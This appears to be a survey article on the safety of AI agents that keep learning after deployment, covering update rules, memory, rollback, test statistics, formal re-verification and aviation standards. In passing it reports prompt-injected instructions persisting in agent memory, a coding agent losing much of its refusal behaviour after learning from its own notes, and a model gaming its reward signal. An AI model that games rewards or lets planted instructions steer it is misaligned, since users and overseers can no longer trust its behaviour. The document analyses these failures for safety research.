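# Safety Problems of Agents That Keep Learning After Deployment

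## What it means for an agent to learn after deployment

An agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. It may steer a robot arm, warn a driver or sort mail. Deployment is the point at which an agent moves from testing to real use. Many agents have finished learning by then, but others continue. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, gives as examples recommender systems that adapt to individual preferences and voice recognition systems that adapt to a user's voice. Some newer assistants that run on large language models (neural networks that produce text) write notes about their users and read those notes weeks later.

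An adaptive agent is one whose behaviour changes because of what it experiences after release. A frozen agent keeps the learned state it had at release, even if machine learning produced that state. The distinction matters for safety because developers test agents before releasing them. A snapshot evaluation, meaning a safety test of one version at one time, still describes a frozen agent years later. It may no longer describe an adaptive agent, because ordinary use, a user's mistake or an attacker may have changed it substantially since release.

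The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, separate a system's building phase from its use phase and treat adaptiveness as something a system may show during use. Under the guidelines, a system that has adapted "may produce different results from the previous system for the same inputs". A practical test for adaptation is therefore to save a set of inputs, run them again later from a fresh start, and compare the results.

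### Why people want agents that adapt

Miller, Massey and Gardner gave early reasons for a system to keep learning after deployment in *Safe Adaptation in an Automotive Vehicle*. They described the Driver Advocate, which Motorola was starting to develop in 2002. The system was meant to monitor a driver's attention and choose how to present warnings and other information, while the driver kept control of the vehicle. They argued that one fixed design would not work because drivers differ in ability and vehicles differ in performance, and that measuring each driver and vehicle once would not be enough because both change over time.

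They planned four kinds of adaptation:

- The operating model, the system's picture of its own workings, would change when a sensor failed or a mechanic fitted a different one.
- Driver task preferences would cover matters of taste, such as visual or audible alerts, or no alert at all for a slight lane deviation.
- Driver capability would record how well this driver copes. Some people can take a sharp bend at speed, and others would skid.
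- Short-term behaviour would handle passing situations. A driver fiddling with the radio might get a sound in place of the usual highlighted brake lights.

The project had barely begun, so these were plans and not results, and the planners already wanted formal constraints on whatever the system learned.

### The update loop

Recent work on language-model agents describes learning in use with one short formula. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, who study how such learning can go wrong, write it in essentially this form:

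θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), τ(t), r(t))

The step t may be one task, one conversation or one night's batch of data. The symbols stand for the following.

- θ(t) is the learned state at step t, meaning whatever stores the effects of experience. Shao and colleagues divide it into the language model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), its memory, its tools and its workflow, which is the order in which the agent uses its parts.
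- τ(t), the trajectory, is the record of what the agent observed and did during the step.
- r(t) is the feedback signal, the measurement the agent learns from. It can come from outside, as a rating, a click or a passed test, or from the agent's own critique of its work.
- f is the update rule, the procedure that turns all this into a new learned state. One such change is an update.

A frozen agent's state θ does not change after release, so θ(t+1) = θ(t) at every step. If the agent is adaptive, its current state depends on the released state θ(0) and on everything that has happened since. Two people who install identical copies on the same day can therefore have different agents by the end of the month.

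*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) states the usual design goal as choosing f to maximise the agent's total utility across all its tasks. This goal includes safety only if someone adds it, for example as a constraint on behaviour that no update may break. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes room for such a constraint by splitting f into stages in which the agent proposes candidate updates, selects one or none, and commits the selected update. Whether to authorise the update is a separate question, settled before the commit, because an update that worked once carries "evidence of usefulness, not permission for broader reuse".

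Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that θ can include parts of f, as when an agent rewrites the code that governs its own updates. The learning procedure then changes along with what the agent has learned.

Lin and colleagues call an agent "self-evolving" only if some signal steers its changes towards better performance, the changes outlast the session, and no human approves each step. An assistant that only appends every message to a log does not meet the first condition. It still counts as adaptive if old log entries alter what it does next, and most of the safety questions apply to it too.

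### One email assistant, four ways to build it

Suppose an assistant sorts email into folders for a bookkeeper called Ines and can mark messages as read. One of her suppliers, a printing firm, puts so many special offers in its monthly invoice that the assistant files it under Newsletters. Ines moves it to Bills. The assistant's design determines what happens to her correction.

The frozen assistant has nowhere to keep the correction, so it files next month's invoice in Newsletters again. This is irritating but easy to reason about. The version Ines uses in June is the one the makers tested, they can examine it at leisure, and there is no update to undo. Frozen weights are still the norm. Chen and colleagues, writing in October 2026, describe deployed language models as largely static.

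The second version stores preferences in memory. It saves a sentence, "mail from the printing firm goes to Bills", and adds it to the language model's input whenever a similar message arrives. The model's weights don't change. The update takes seconds and applies to the next invoice. Ines can read the entry and delete it if the product shows it to her.

Real products give users only part of that. ChatGPT keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, but OpenAI says the details it draws from past chats can change over time as the system updates what is helpful to remember. OpenAI also says the memory summary that users can open may not include everything the system can draw on. Lin and colleagues list ChatGPT as their example of a static agent. That description fits its weights but not how it works for a user with memory switched on, so it makes more sense to ask which part of a product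 adapts than whether the product does.

The third version writes its own rules. After a few corrections, it decides that any message with "invoice" in the name of an attachment goes to Bills, marked as read. It might add this rule overnight, after going through the day's corrections. The rule came from a few drags concerning one printing firm, but it now applies to mail from senders Ines has never heard of, including a fraudster with a fake invoice. Reading the rule does not tell her which future messages will match. Deleting it stops further damage, but it does not bring messages already marked as read back to her attention, and any second rule that the assistant derived from the first stays in force. Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing such derived rules. They also note that the same content can be harmless as passing text, unsafe as a lasting memory and critical as a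 workflow rule, which is roughly how Ines's drags came to affect the fraudster's invoice.

Some agents already write a milder form of rule for themselves. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes how Claude Code, a programming agent, keeps notes on the user's corrections and preferences, alongside a file of instructions that the user writes. The agent loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes into every session. According to Anthropic, the model treats both the notes and the instructions as context, not enforced configuration, so a user who wants an action blocked every time must set up a hook, which is a check that runs before the agent uses a tool. Ines's rule could be either advice to a language model or executable code. If it were advice, the model could notice that a sender looks suspicious, but it could also ignore the rule on a good invoice, whereas executable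 code would file every match.

The fourth version retrains its weights. In *Learning as emails arrive*, a textbook treatment of an email classifier, Winn explains that a maker might want this because the classifier should learn from a message as soon as the user replies to it or clearly is not going to, so one round of training at the start is not enough. Google built such a system at scale for Gmail's Priority Inbox. *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, by Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, describes how it ranks messages by the probability that the user will soon act on them. The system computes this probability from a score, which it gets by applying a shared set of weights and a personal set to features of each message, such as how much of the sender's mail the user reads. It keeps the shared weights fixed and updates the personal ones as it learns.

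The feedback signal is an error, e. If the user opens or replies to the message within a set period, e = 1 − p. If the user had the chance to see it and did nothing, e = −p. If the user never had the chance, e = 0 and the system learns nothing. With x for the features and w for the personal weights, each weight then changes as follows:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + xᵢ · sgn(e) · max(|e| − ε, 0) / (‖x‖² + 1/(2C))

Here sgn(e) is the sign of the error, so the weights go up when the system underrates a message and down when it overrates one. The system ignores errors smaller than the tolerance ε. A larger C makes the step bigger, and Google raises C when the evidence is strong, such as when a user corrects a label by hand.

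In an invented example, a message has two features, both equal to 1, and a predicted probability of 0.2. The user replies, so e = 0.8. With ε = 0.1 and C = 0.5, each weight rises by 0.7/3, or about 0.23, which raises the predicted probability for an identical message to about 0.29. If the user had instead marked the message as important by hand, and C were raised to 5, the new probability would be about 0.33.

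On 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand, the global model alone was wrong 45% of the time. Adding personal weights cut the error to 38%, and adding a personal threshold for what counts as important cut it to 31%. Users mostly mark messages that the system got wrong, so these rates overstate its errors on everyday mail, and the differences between them are more informative than the rates themselves. The threshold changes in real time when a user marks several messages in the same direction, while the weights change in batches.

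Learned weights are harder to inspect than a stored sentence. Each weight in Priority Inbox belongs to a known feature, so an engineer could in principle read a user's model, though for privacy the team looked only at the models of their own accounts. Ines could not read her own model. In a large language model, one habit may depend on a great many weights at once, so even an engineer would struggle to find it by reading them.

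If the maker keeps copies of an agent's weights, it can return the agent to an earlier learned state, which is called rollback. Reloading last Tuesday's weights restores last Tuesday's agent exactly, but loses everything the agent has learned since. Lin and colleagues' claim that weight changes "cannot be precisely rolled back" is therefore too strong when copies exist. Removing one lesson while keeping the later ones is harder, even in a model as simple as Gmail's. The model's error on each message depends on the weights that earlier updates left behind, so subtracting one old update does not produce the weights that would have arisen without it. Replaying the whole history without the bad message would produce them, but Google deletes the message features after training.

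### Three cases that resemble an adaptive agent

Suppose Ines leaves bookkeeping for a job at a school. Her mail changes completely, and the frozen assistant makes many more mistakes. The assistant itself has not changed, so if its makers rerun January's messages, they get January's answers, but to Ines it seems to have got worse. In a changing world, both frozen and adaptive agents raise the question of how long a test result stays relevant and who keeps measuring after release. Only an adaptive agent also raises the question of what a user or an attacker may have taught it. When its performance drops, somebody has to work out whether the change in mail or an update caused the drop.

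A frozen agent can also seem to learn within a single session. Ines types that the printing firm's messages are bills, and the assistant files the rest of the batch correctly because her sentence is part of the text it reads with each message. Researchers call this in-context learning. The new behaviour disappears when the session ends because the assistant no longer has her sentence to read. The Driver Advocate's switch to an audible alert for a distracted driver is similar if it leaves no change in the system once the driver looks up.

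Adaptation differs from this case because its effects persist, but the literature does not distinguish the two consistently. Gao and colleagues require an update to have a lasting effect on behaviour, yet their survey also counts learning within a single task as self-evolution. One method they describe even adjusts the model's weights for a single difficult input and then resets them. Judged by its later behaviour, that agent is still frozen even though its weights changed temporarily, whereas an assistant that keeps one sentence of text overnight has adapted.

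Both static and adaptive agents may follow hostile instructions hidden in text such as an email. Lin and colleagues explain that resetting a static agent clears the damage. But an adaptive agent may have copied the instructions into memory, trained on them or turned them into a tool, in which case they outlast the session without further effort from the attacker.

The hardest case to classify is a product that its maker retrains and reissues. Traditionally, releases were months apart. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company Cursor shortened this to about five hours for Composer, its programming model. ("RL" is reinforcement learning, or training by reward.) Cursor collects billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from users' work with the current version. It converts the users' reactions into reward signals,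 adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions, and releases it if the results are good. The weights of a released version do not change while people use it.

Composer raises all the same questions about the feedback signal as the adaptive agent, including whether the model will find ways to score well without being useful, which Jackson and colleagues say it did. In both cases, each update also produces a different model from the one last tested. But Cursor can test each version once on behalf of all its users, and a single user's correction has little effect among billions of tokens. These tests before release are a form of re-verification, which means checking again after an update that a required property still holds. If Ines's assistant adopts a new rule at two in the morning, it starts filing by that rule immediately, and unless its makers have built in a check,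 the first person who could notice a mistake is Ines.

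## Why safety analyses have assumed an agent that stays fixed

Developers who test an agent before release and then vouch for it in use rely on an argument that they rarely write out:

1. Tests or proofs have shown that this version behaves safely under certain conditions.
2. The agent in use is this version.
3. The conditions of use match the conditions of the test.
4. So the agent in use behaves safely.

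Anyone can check that a frozen agent is the tested version by comparing its installed files with the tested ones. An adaptive agent's files stop matching after its first update. Once Ines's email assistant has written itself a rule about invoices, the makers' test results are for an earlier version of the assistant.

Testing a system under the conditions it will meet in use is hard even when it stops learning at release. *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) cites a model that predicted how much work a software project would take. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the true figures in the data it had learned from, but under 0.25 on data from another project.

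Learning makes the match even harder, because an adaptive agent changes its surroundings and then learns from the result. If the assistant marks invoices as read, Ines stops opening them. An update rule that treats unopened messages as unimportant will then count the unopened invoices as evidence that she agrees. A frozen assistant could also lead her to stop opening invoices, but it would not learn from the change.

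Miller and colleagues, who planned Motorola's Driver Advocate, defined safety as never making a driver more likely to choose wrongly than they would be without the system. The standard is sensible, but a driver who has relied on warnings for two years may drive worse without them than on the day of the test, which would make the standard easier to meet.

### What 3,000 clean trials are worth after an update

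Suppose the assistant's makers fear one failure above all, which is hiding a message that Ines needed to see. They run the June version on 3,000 messages, drawn at random from mail like hers, and it never happens. If the true failure rate were p and the trials were independent, the chance of such a clean run would be

(1 − p)^3000

For p = 1/1,000 this comes to 0.0497, or about 5%. An assistant with a failure rate that high or higher would have failed at least once in about 95% of such tests, so the clean run supports a rate below about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, n clean trials support a rate below 3/n at that confidence level. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the makers would need about 30,000 clean trials, and for 1 in a million, about three million.

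Then the assistant adopts its overnight rule. Let δ be the share of messages that the old and new versions treat differently. On all other messages, the new version fails exactly where the old one did. On the messages it treats differently, nobody has tested it, and for all the trials show it could fail every time. Hence

p(new) ≤ p(old) + δ

If 4% of Ines's mail has an attachment with "invoice" in its name, and the rule changes what happens to all of it, the old trials now show only that the failure rate is below 4.1%, or about 1 in 24. The new version probably fails much less often than that, but the old trials are no longer evidence that it does.

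The bound is useful when δ is small and someone can measure it. If the update is a written rule, the makers can measure δ by running the rule over old mail and counting the messages it catches. Retraining may change how the agent treats messages that nobody thought to check, and showing that δ is below 1 in 1,000 then takes about 3,000 comparisons, as many as testing the new version from scratch. The comparisons still take less work than those tests, because a program can detect when the two versions differ, while a person has to judge whether a message was safe to hide.

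Some safety evidence still holds after an update because the update cannot change the behaviour it covers. For example, an assistant that has no permission to delete mail will not delete any, whatever it learns about invoices. In her work on re-verification, Diana Gordon looks for arguments like this, which make it unnecessary to check the whole agent again.

Without such an argument, the makers have to repeat the test. If an assistant learns every night, repeating the 3,000-message test takes about 1.1 million trials a year for each user, because every user has a different assistant. Repeated testing also lets some bad versions through. A version that fails once in 500 messages has about a 1 in 400 chance of passing. If the assistant produced such a version every night and the makers installed every version that passed, they would install a bad one about once every 13 months.

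Miller and colleagues planned to run each newly adapted agent in the car alongside its predecessor until they had enough experience to trust the new one. They listed how long that would take as an open question. If a driver meets ten situations a day in which the system could give dangerous advice, 3,000 trials without a failure take 300 days. By then the driver has changed, and the agent has probably proposed other updates.

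### Proofs describe a written agent

A proof can cover cases that no test reached because it reasons about a description of the agent, but that description has to be accurate and stay accurate. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) shows how much such a proof assumes. In one of its examples, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up.

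They proposed that users should be able to state limits, such as this one:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", so the limit requires every file f to be on a backup tape or still exist. The agent respects a limit if every file that meets it at the start still meets it after each of the agent's actions. If W₀ is the state of the world before the agent acts, Wⱼ is the state after its jth action, and C is the limit applied to one particular file, then C must hold in every Wⱼ if it holds in W₀.

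The agent plans before it acts. Each time it considers adding an action to the plan, it goes through that action's listed effects and works out whether any of them would break a limit. Deleting a file called paper.tex would, if the paper is not on tape. Weld and Etzioni give the planner four ways to respond:

- It can go ahead if the effect was already true at the start, which it is not here, because the paper exists.
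- It can prevent the harmful effect, if the effect happens only under certain conditions. Deletion is unconditional, so this is no help either.
- It can make the effect harmless, in this case by copying the paper to tape.
- It can drop the action and look for another way to free up space.

These limits override the user's orders. If the agent can free up space only by destroying the paper, it must refuse. Under a weaker kind of limit, called restore, the agent must clean up after itself, for instance by recompressing any file it had to unpack, unless this conflicts with an order.

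The check is quick, but it depends on strong assumptions: the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, nothing else changes the world, actions have exactly predictable effects, and each action's description lists everything it changes. If the agent learns a new action, "tidy folder", that deletes old drafts, but writes a description that omits the deletion, the check will pass and the agent will delete the drafts.

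The guarantee fails when learning changes the action descriptions, the limits or the checker. It would still hold for an agent that learned only which plans to try first, because every plan would go through the same check. The assumption that the whole agent stays fixed is therefore stronger than this proof requires.

Weld and Etzioni closed by asking how to weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information. Researchers later relaxed the demand for predictable effects by using Markov decision processes, which give a probability to each possible outcome of an action. They proved that their algorithm obeyed constraints that forbid or require particular behaviour, and tried it in a real deployment. Such a proof still depends on its model. If the agent learns new probabilities, someone has to recompute the behaviour, and if those probabilities are wrong, the proof doesn't guarantee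 that the agent will obey the constraints in the real world.

Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, gives a proof short enough to show what one change can do. A robot clears rubbish from a grid. If it holds nothing and its square is clean, it goes to another square, preferring one where it knows there is rubbish. If it holds nothing and there is rubbish on its square, it picks the rubbish up. If it is carrying rubbish, it moves to a bin, and once there it drops the load. It also inspects any square it does not yet know about. Winikoff measures how much work is left with

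M = h/2 + Σ w(ℓ)

Here h is the amount the robot is holding and w(ℓ) is the amount it believes is lying on square ℓ. For a square it has not inspected, w is one more than the largest amount any square holds. Picking up t units removes t from the ground but adds only t/2 to the first term, so M falls. Dropping a load and inspecting a square also lower M. Moving leaves M unchanged, but the robot never moves twice in a row, so M keeps falling until it reaches zero, at which point the grid is clean and the robot is empty-handed.

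The robot is inefficient because it walks to the bin after every pick-up, even when it has room for more. Winikoff describes an improvement that replaces "holds nothing" with "has room left" in the rules for going to known rubbish and picking it up. If the robot learned this change by itself, two rules would apply when it stood half-loaded on a square with rubbish, one to pick up the rubbish and one to carry its load to the bin. Two rules would also apply at the bin, one to drop the load and one to go back to the rubbish. A robot that chose to leave both times would walk between the bin and the same pile forever, while one that always took the first matching rule in Winikoff's list would avoid this loop. The change may be a good one, but the old proof cannot show that, because it relied on the robot being empty-handed whenever it went to pick something up.

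Winikoff reported in 2010 that researchers were still verifying toy agent programs, such as a six-line program with three agents. Model checking, the most common verification method, searches every state that a model of the system can reach. According to Menzies and Pecheur, people have to write that model, run the search and often rewrite the model several times before the search finishes. They warn that adaptation "might render obsolete any pre-adaption certification". Faster tools shorten the work, but each proof still needs an up-to-date description of the agent and of what it must not do.

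### Tests cover few of the states an agent could reach

Even a system that doesn't learn can use up the resources available for testing it. Menzies and Pecheur describe NASA's Remote Agent, software that planned and carried out activities on the Deep Space One probe, some 60 million miles from Earth, without help from mission control. The team documented about 611 tests before launch. Roughly 570 of them ran on fast simulations with no flight hardware, 11 used spare flight hardware, and one used the actual satellite. The more closely a test rig resembled the real spacecraft, the slower it ran and the more teams were waiting to use it.

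Even if all 611 tests had been clean and representative, they could have shown only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 200. In flight, the software froze soon after it took control. A combination of timings that had never occurred in a year of testing had left two of its processes waiting for each other. Two days later the team restarted it, and it completed all its objectives.

The Remote Agent could make a new plan when hardware failed, but its makers knew the planning program they had launched. The makers of an agent that learns must also consider the states that experience could put it into. If an agent can adopt or reject each of 20 independent rules, it has just over a million possible learned states, and testing each state 3,000 times would take more than three billion trials. Language-model agents also write rules that nobody listed beforehand.

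Industrial users had met the problem on a smaller scale. Winikoff quotes a report on an agent system for steelmaking that performed very well in all its tests. But before releasing it for production, its developers would have had to test every steel recipe with every possible configuration of cooling boxes.

Menzies and Pecheur proposed checks on the learner itself rather than a ban on learning. One check was whether its accuracy levels off as it sees more examples. In their learning curves for six data sets, accuracy levelled off on some sets, while others plainly needed more data. A flat curve is good evidence about average accuracy but weak evidence about a failure that happens once in 1,000 cases, because such a failure hardly changes the average.

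### Standards, and who answers for the result

Safety standards reflect these difficulties. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, with level 4 the most demanding. From level 2 upwards, its 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults and against dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself while running. A developer can still use either technique by giving reasons that the assessor accepts. The standard also calls for an analysis of the effects of any software change before anyone makes it. An assistant that rewrites its own rules would have to carry out that analysis itself or wait for someone who can.

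Aviation regulators have addressed machine learning more directly. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in use, from learning AI, which keeps changing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning that assists or cooperates with people. The guidance covers models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, and excludes learning in operation.

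Binding rules are developing in the same way. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised learning, from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, from unlabelled data. EASA says a proposed later issue of the guidance adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation.

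Reinforcement learning is a way to train a model, and a developer can train a controller by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it. The addition therefore does not by itself allow aircraft to learn in flight.

The industry standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are developing a matching standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aeronautical systems that contain machine learning, through a joint committee founded in 2019. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The standard initially focuses on offline supervised learning. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's list of documents, puts reinforcement learning in a separate report on the standard's gaps, with a target of June 2027. Some researchers already want assurance to continue after approval, and *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) proposes a methodology for continuous safety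 assurance over a system's whole life.

A fixed version also makes it easier to decide who is responsible for a failure. Winikoff notes that developers have to convince both the people who rely on a system and those who will be liable if it fails. The maker of a frozen agent can take responsibility for a particular file, and investigators can run that file again after an accident. When Ines's assistant hides a supplier's final demand, the cause may lie in the makers' update rule, in her own corrections, or in something the assistant learned from a fraudster's email. Investigators can't tell which unless someone saved the assistant's learned state from that morning. The EU and medical-device regulators have their own ways of dividing this responsibility between makers and users, but even without regulation, a company's lawyers have reason to prefer a product that doesn't change.

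### Safety and learning grew up in different fields

There are also historical reasons for assuming a fixed agent. In 1994, Weld and Etzioni listed as an open question how agent safety relates to software safety, which already had its own literature. Their planner came from research that took the agent's knowledge of its actions as given, while people who studied learning mostly measured whether it improved performance. In 2010, Winikoff still found little work on assuring that agents behave correctly, and wrote that agent researchers had only recently begun to pay much attention to testing.

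The symposium "Safe Learning Agents" was an early attempt to bring the subjects together. *2002 AAAI Spring Symposium Series* (2002) lists it among nine symposia that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held at Stanford from 25 to 27 March 2002. Its papers included the Driver Advocate plan, and its contributors wanted agents that people could rely on while those agents were still learning. Under one definition proposed there, an agent is safe if people can trust their model of it and predict its future behaviour, including how learning will change that behaviour. This requires more than a low failure rate, since an agent might improve with every update and still surprise its user.

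Participants in AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* symposium disagreed on how to make learning agents safe. Some argued that agents should learn by logic-based methods, whose results people can analyse, and that reinforcement learning was a poor candidate. Yet the programme also lists a paper on making reinforcement learning safe through Lyapunov design, a technique from control engineering for proving that a system is stable. Another complaint was that most research ignored how long learning takes and how much time a learned behaviour has to act. Other titles concern primates, the "social pathologies" of adaptive agents and the alignment of an agent's values with its user's. This range suggests that the question did not belong to any established field, although one symposium is weak evidence for that.

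### Language models and the snapshot

Most safety tests of language models are snapshot evaluations, which test a model at one point in time. Shao and colleagues make this point about research on misalignment and on jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety training). A snapshot is the right test for a model with fixed weights and no memory, and it lets people compare models from the same starting point. The score becomes misleading if people keep quoting it after the model is given a memory, because a test that starts with an empty memory measures only how the model behaves on a user's first day.

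The gap can be large. Shao and colleagues tested a Qwen3-based coding agent before and after it drew lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming problems. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at the start, but only 54.4% when it could consult its notes from those problems. Its weights had not changed, so comparing only the model files would not have shown that the agent differed from the tested version.

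Testing again later helps, but the choice of what to measure also matters. In a survey of 683 papers, Chen and colleagues found that researchers seldom evaluate an agent after it has resumed learning. They also point out that common scores, such as the share of attacks an agent blocks, record only local outcomes. If a malicious instruction enters an agent's memory and a filter stops the resulting action, the score is the same whether or not the instruction is still there, though a remaining instruction may work later by another route. One successful path is enough to prove that an attack exists, but showing that an agent has recovered requires checking every relevant place where the stored instruction could become active again. Chen and colleagues therefore ask for tests that follow the same learned state over time and let the agent keep learning after a repair.

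### Freezing an agent does not freeze the world

One objection to this caution is that freezing an agent is itself unsafe. If a mechanic replaced one of the car's sensors with a different model, a Driver Advocate frozen at the factory would keep interpreting the new sensor as if it were the old one. Its files would be identical to the tested version, but it would be running under conditions that differ from those of the test.

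The usual reply is to keep testing and releasing new frozen versions, as Cursor does with its programming model. With each release, the version in use is again the one that was tested, and the maker can update the test conditions at the same time. This is a good answer for changes that affect all users and arrive more slowly than the releases, such as new kinds of junk mail, if the makers can collect and test against them quickly enough.

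Testing each release works less well when the maker compares it only with the one before. If each version may score 1% worse than the last on a safety measure, the score can fall by almost 40% over fifty releases. At Cursor's five-hour intervals, fifty releases take less than eleven days. Makers can prevent this decline by holding every release to a fixed standard. They also have to renew the test cases, because an agent that keeps passing January's tests has shown only that it can still handle January's conditions.

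Some changes happen too fast for the maker to release an update. When a sensor fails on the motorway, for example, the vehicle must respond within seconds. If the maker foresaw the failure, it can often program a response beforehand, such as ignoring the dead sensor and telling the driver, and test that response like any other fixed behaviour.

Memory causes a different problem, because a user's saved notes usually stay when a maker replaces the language model underneath an assistant. The new model may follow a note that the old one sensibly ignored, and tests with an empty memory will not reveal this. Makers could test each release with a collection of realistic memories, but no collection will contain exactly what Ines's assistant has written about her suppliers.

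Differences between people are the hardest thing to handle through shared releases, and they were a large part of the reason for making agents adapt. No shared release could have supplied the personal weights and thresholds that made Gmail's Priority Inbox more accurate. A maker that wants to keep this benefit cannot test every personal version in advance. It can test the update rule on many simulated users and limit what the rule may change, but then it has to show that the agent stays safe in every learned state the rule can produce.

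## When a checked property survives learning

Developers do not have to test every state that learning could produce if they control each update. They can recheck the property, limit the agent to choices that cannot break it, keep the old version ready to take over, or require statistical evidence that the property still holds before they install the new version. Each method requires someone to specify the property first, and the agent may still cause harm that person did not anticipate.

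### Checking a plan after each change

Gordon, in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), took up Weld and Etzioni's call for agents that obey safety limits, and asked how an agent could keep obeying them while it learned. Her agents follow plans written as finite-state automata, which consist of states joined by arrows. Each arrow is labeled with the actions that take the agent from one state to the next. A plan permits many sequences of actions, and another part of the agent chooses among them. A property holds for the plan if every permitted sequence satisfies it, so it holds whichever sequence the agent chooses.

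Gordon focuses on two kinds of property. An invariance property forbids something at all times, such as "never delete a message". A response property requires one event to eventually follow another, such as "after hiding a message, remind Ines about it".

A very small plan for Ines's email assistant could have three states:

- In Start, the assistant fetches the mail and moves to Sorting.
- In Sorting, it can file a message and stay in Sorting, or hide a message and move to Hidden.
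- In Hidden, it can only remind Ines, which takes it back to Sorting.

Both properties hold. No arrow is labeled with a deletion, and a reminder follows every hidden message because a reminder is the only action that leads out of Hidden. For larger plans, a model checker tests the properties and, if it finds a violation, returns the sequence of actions that caused it.

Suppose the assistant learns by removing the option of hiding messages from its plan. All it can do then is fetch the mail and file messages forever. The old plan also permitted that sequence, so the original check covered it. Gordon proves that removing an arrow, or some of the actions on it, never adds a permitted sequence. Any property that held before therefore still holds, and nobody has to check the plan again, however large it is.

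Suppose instead that the assistant learns to stay in Sorting after it hides a message. It has gained no new action, so it still cannot delete anything. But it may now hide one message after another without ever reminding Ines, which breaks the response property. One of Gordon's counterexamples has the same structure, with letters in place of email.

Her results for a single plan come down to three cases:

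| Change to the plan | "Never do X" | "Y eventually follows X" |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an arrow, or some of its actions | Still holds | Still holds |
| Move actions to another existing arrow from the same state, or make them leave the agent where it is | Still holds | May fail |
| Add actions to an arrow, or create an arrow to another state | May fail | May fail |

The first row depends on Gordon's assumption that the learner always leaves the plan complete, with a next state for whatever happens. Without it, an assistant that removed the reminder could hide a message and then have no next step. Her definitions count only sequences that go on forever, so this dead end would not count as a violation, and the response property would formally hold while the message stayed hidden. A maker who relies on the theorem also has to enforce this assumption.

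When several agents each adapt their own plan, fewer changes are safe, and only removals are safe without another check. In Gordon's main example, a rover hands samples to a lander that also sends data to Earth, and the rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting. Suppose the lander learns to stay in its transmitting state at a moment when it used to switch to receiving. The lander has gained no new action, but the rover's plan has not changed, so the rover still moves to its delivering state at that moment and can now deliver during a transmission.

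For the other changes, Gordon wrote algorithms that recheck only what the change could affect. The fastest one for response properties handles an action added to an existing arrow. If the arrow's old action was the required response, the new one must be a response too, and it must never be an action that itself calls for a response. An assistant that learned to archive a hidden message instead of reminding Ines would fail this test. The test is conservative, so it also rejects some harmless changes. For example, if the plan called for two reminders in a row, the assistant could archive the message in place of one and Ines would still get the other, but the test would reject the change.

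Gordon timed the algorithms on randomly generated plans for three agents with 45 states each, which combined into a joint plan with over a million entries. The times are averages over 30 runs:

| Change and property | Full check | Incremental check |
|---|---|---|
| Added action, response property, specialised test | 2,871 seconds | 0.000006 seconds |
| Added action, response property, general algorithm | 2,871 seconds | 2,424 seconds |
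| Any change to one agent's plan, response property | 0.77 seconds | 0.093 seconds |
| Any change to one agent's plan, invariance property | 0.40 seconds | 0.0018 seconds |

The first row shows a speed-up of almost half a billion times, but half of the specialised test's verdicts were false alarms, or a third with 25 states per agent. The test never passed a plan that broke the property, so its errors could only make an agent miss an improvement, and an agent with such a fast test can try many alternatives. The speed-up also overstates the test's advantage, because the full check searched for every violation, and the added actions caused more than 12,500 per plan on average, while the specialised test gave only a yes or no. The runs behind the last two rows had no violations, and the full check took less than a second. The general algorithm's small saving in the second row was not statistically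 significant.

All this works only if learning changes a plan one recognisable step at a time. A round of training on a neural network shifts many weights at once, which does not correspond to a single step such as removing an arrow. But a language model could still choose among the actions a plan permits. Ines's assistant could then learn anything about printing firms, in its weights or its memory, and would still have to remind her after hiding a message. Ordinary code would have to enforce the plan, and the model must not be able to rewrite that code.

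The user or designer writes the property, but Gordon's notation cannot express time limits. The assistant would satisfy "eventually remind Ines" even if it told her about a final demand a year after the deadline. Gordon's method also does not cover plans with probabilities.

### Allowing only choices that are safe in any order

A maker can also give the agent a set of safe choices and let it learn only how to choose among them. Medical-device regulators do something similar when they approve a plan of changes in advance. In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) give the agent a set of controllers, which are programs that turn a machine's current state into commands for its motors. The agent learns which controller to use next, and it reaches its goal even if it picks controllers at random.

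The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which is a number L that depends on the state of a system and falls over time. For a ball rolling on a rough table, L could be the ball's energy, which friction drains until the ball stops. Let T be the set of states that the agent should reach. Perkins and Barto require L to be positive everywhere outside T. They also require every controller on the menu either to bring the system into T or to lower L by at least a fixed amount Δ at each step. From a state s, the system then enters T within

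⌈L(s)/Δ⌉ steps

where the brackets mean rounding up. If L starts at 2 and falls by at least 0.1 at each step, it would be down to zero after 20 steps. But L is positive outside T, so the system must have entered T by then. The argument holds whatever the agent has learned. Winikoff's measure of the rubbish left to collect did the same job in the proof about the cleaning robot.

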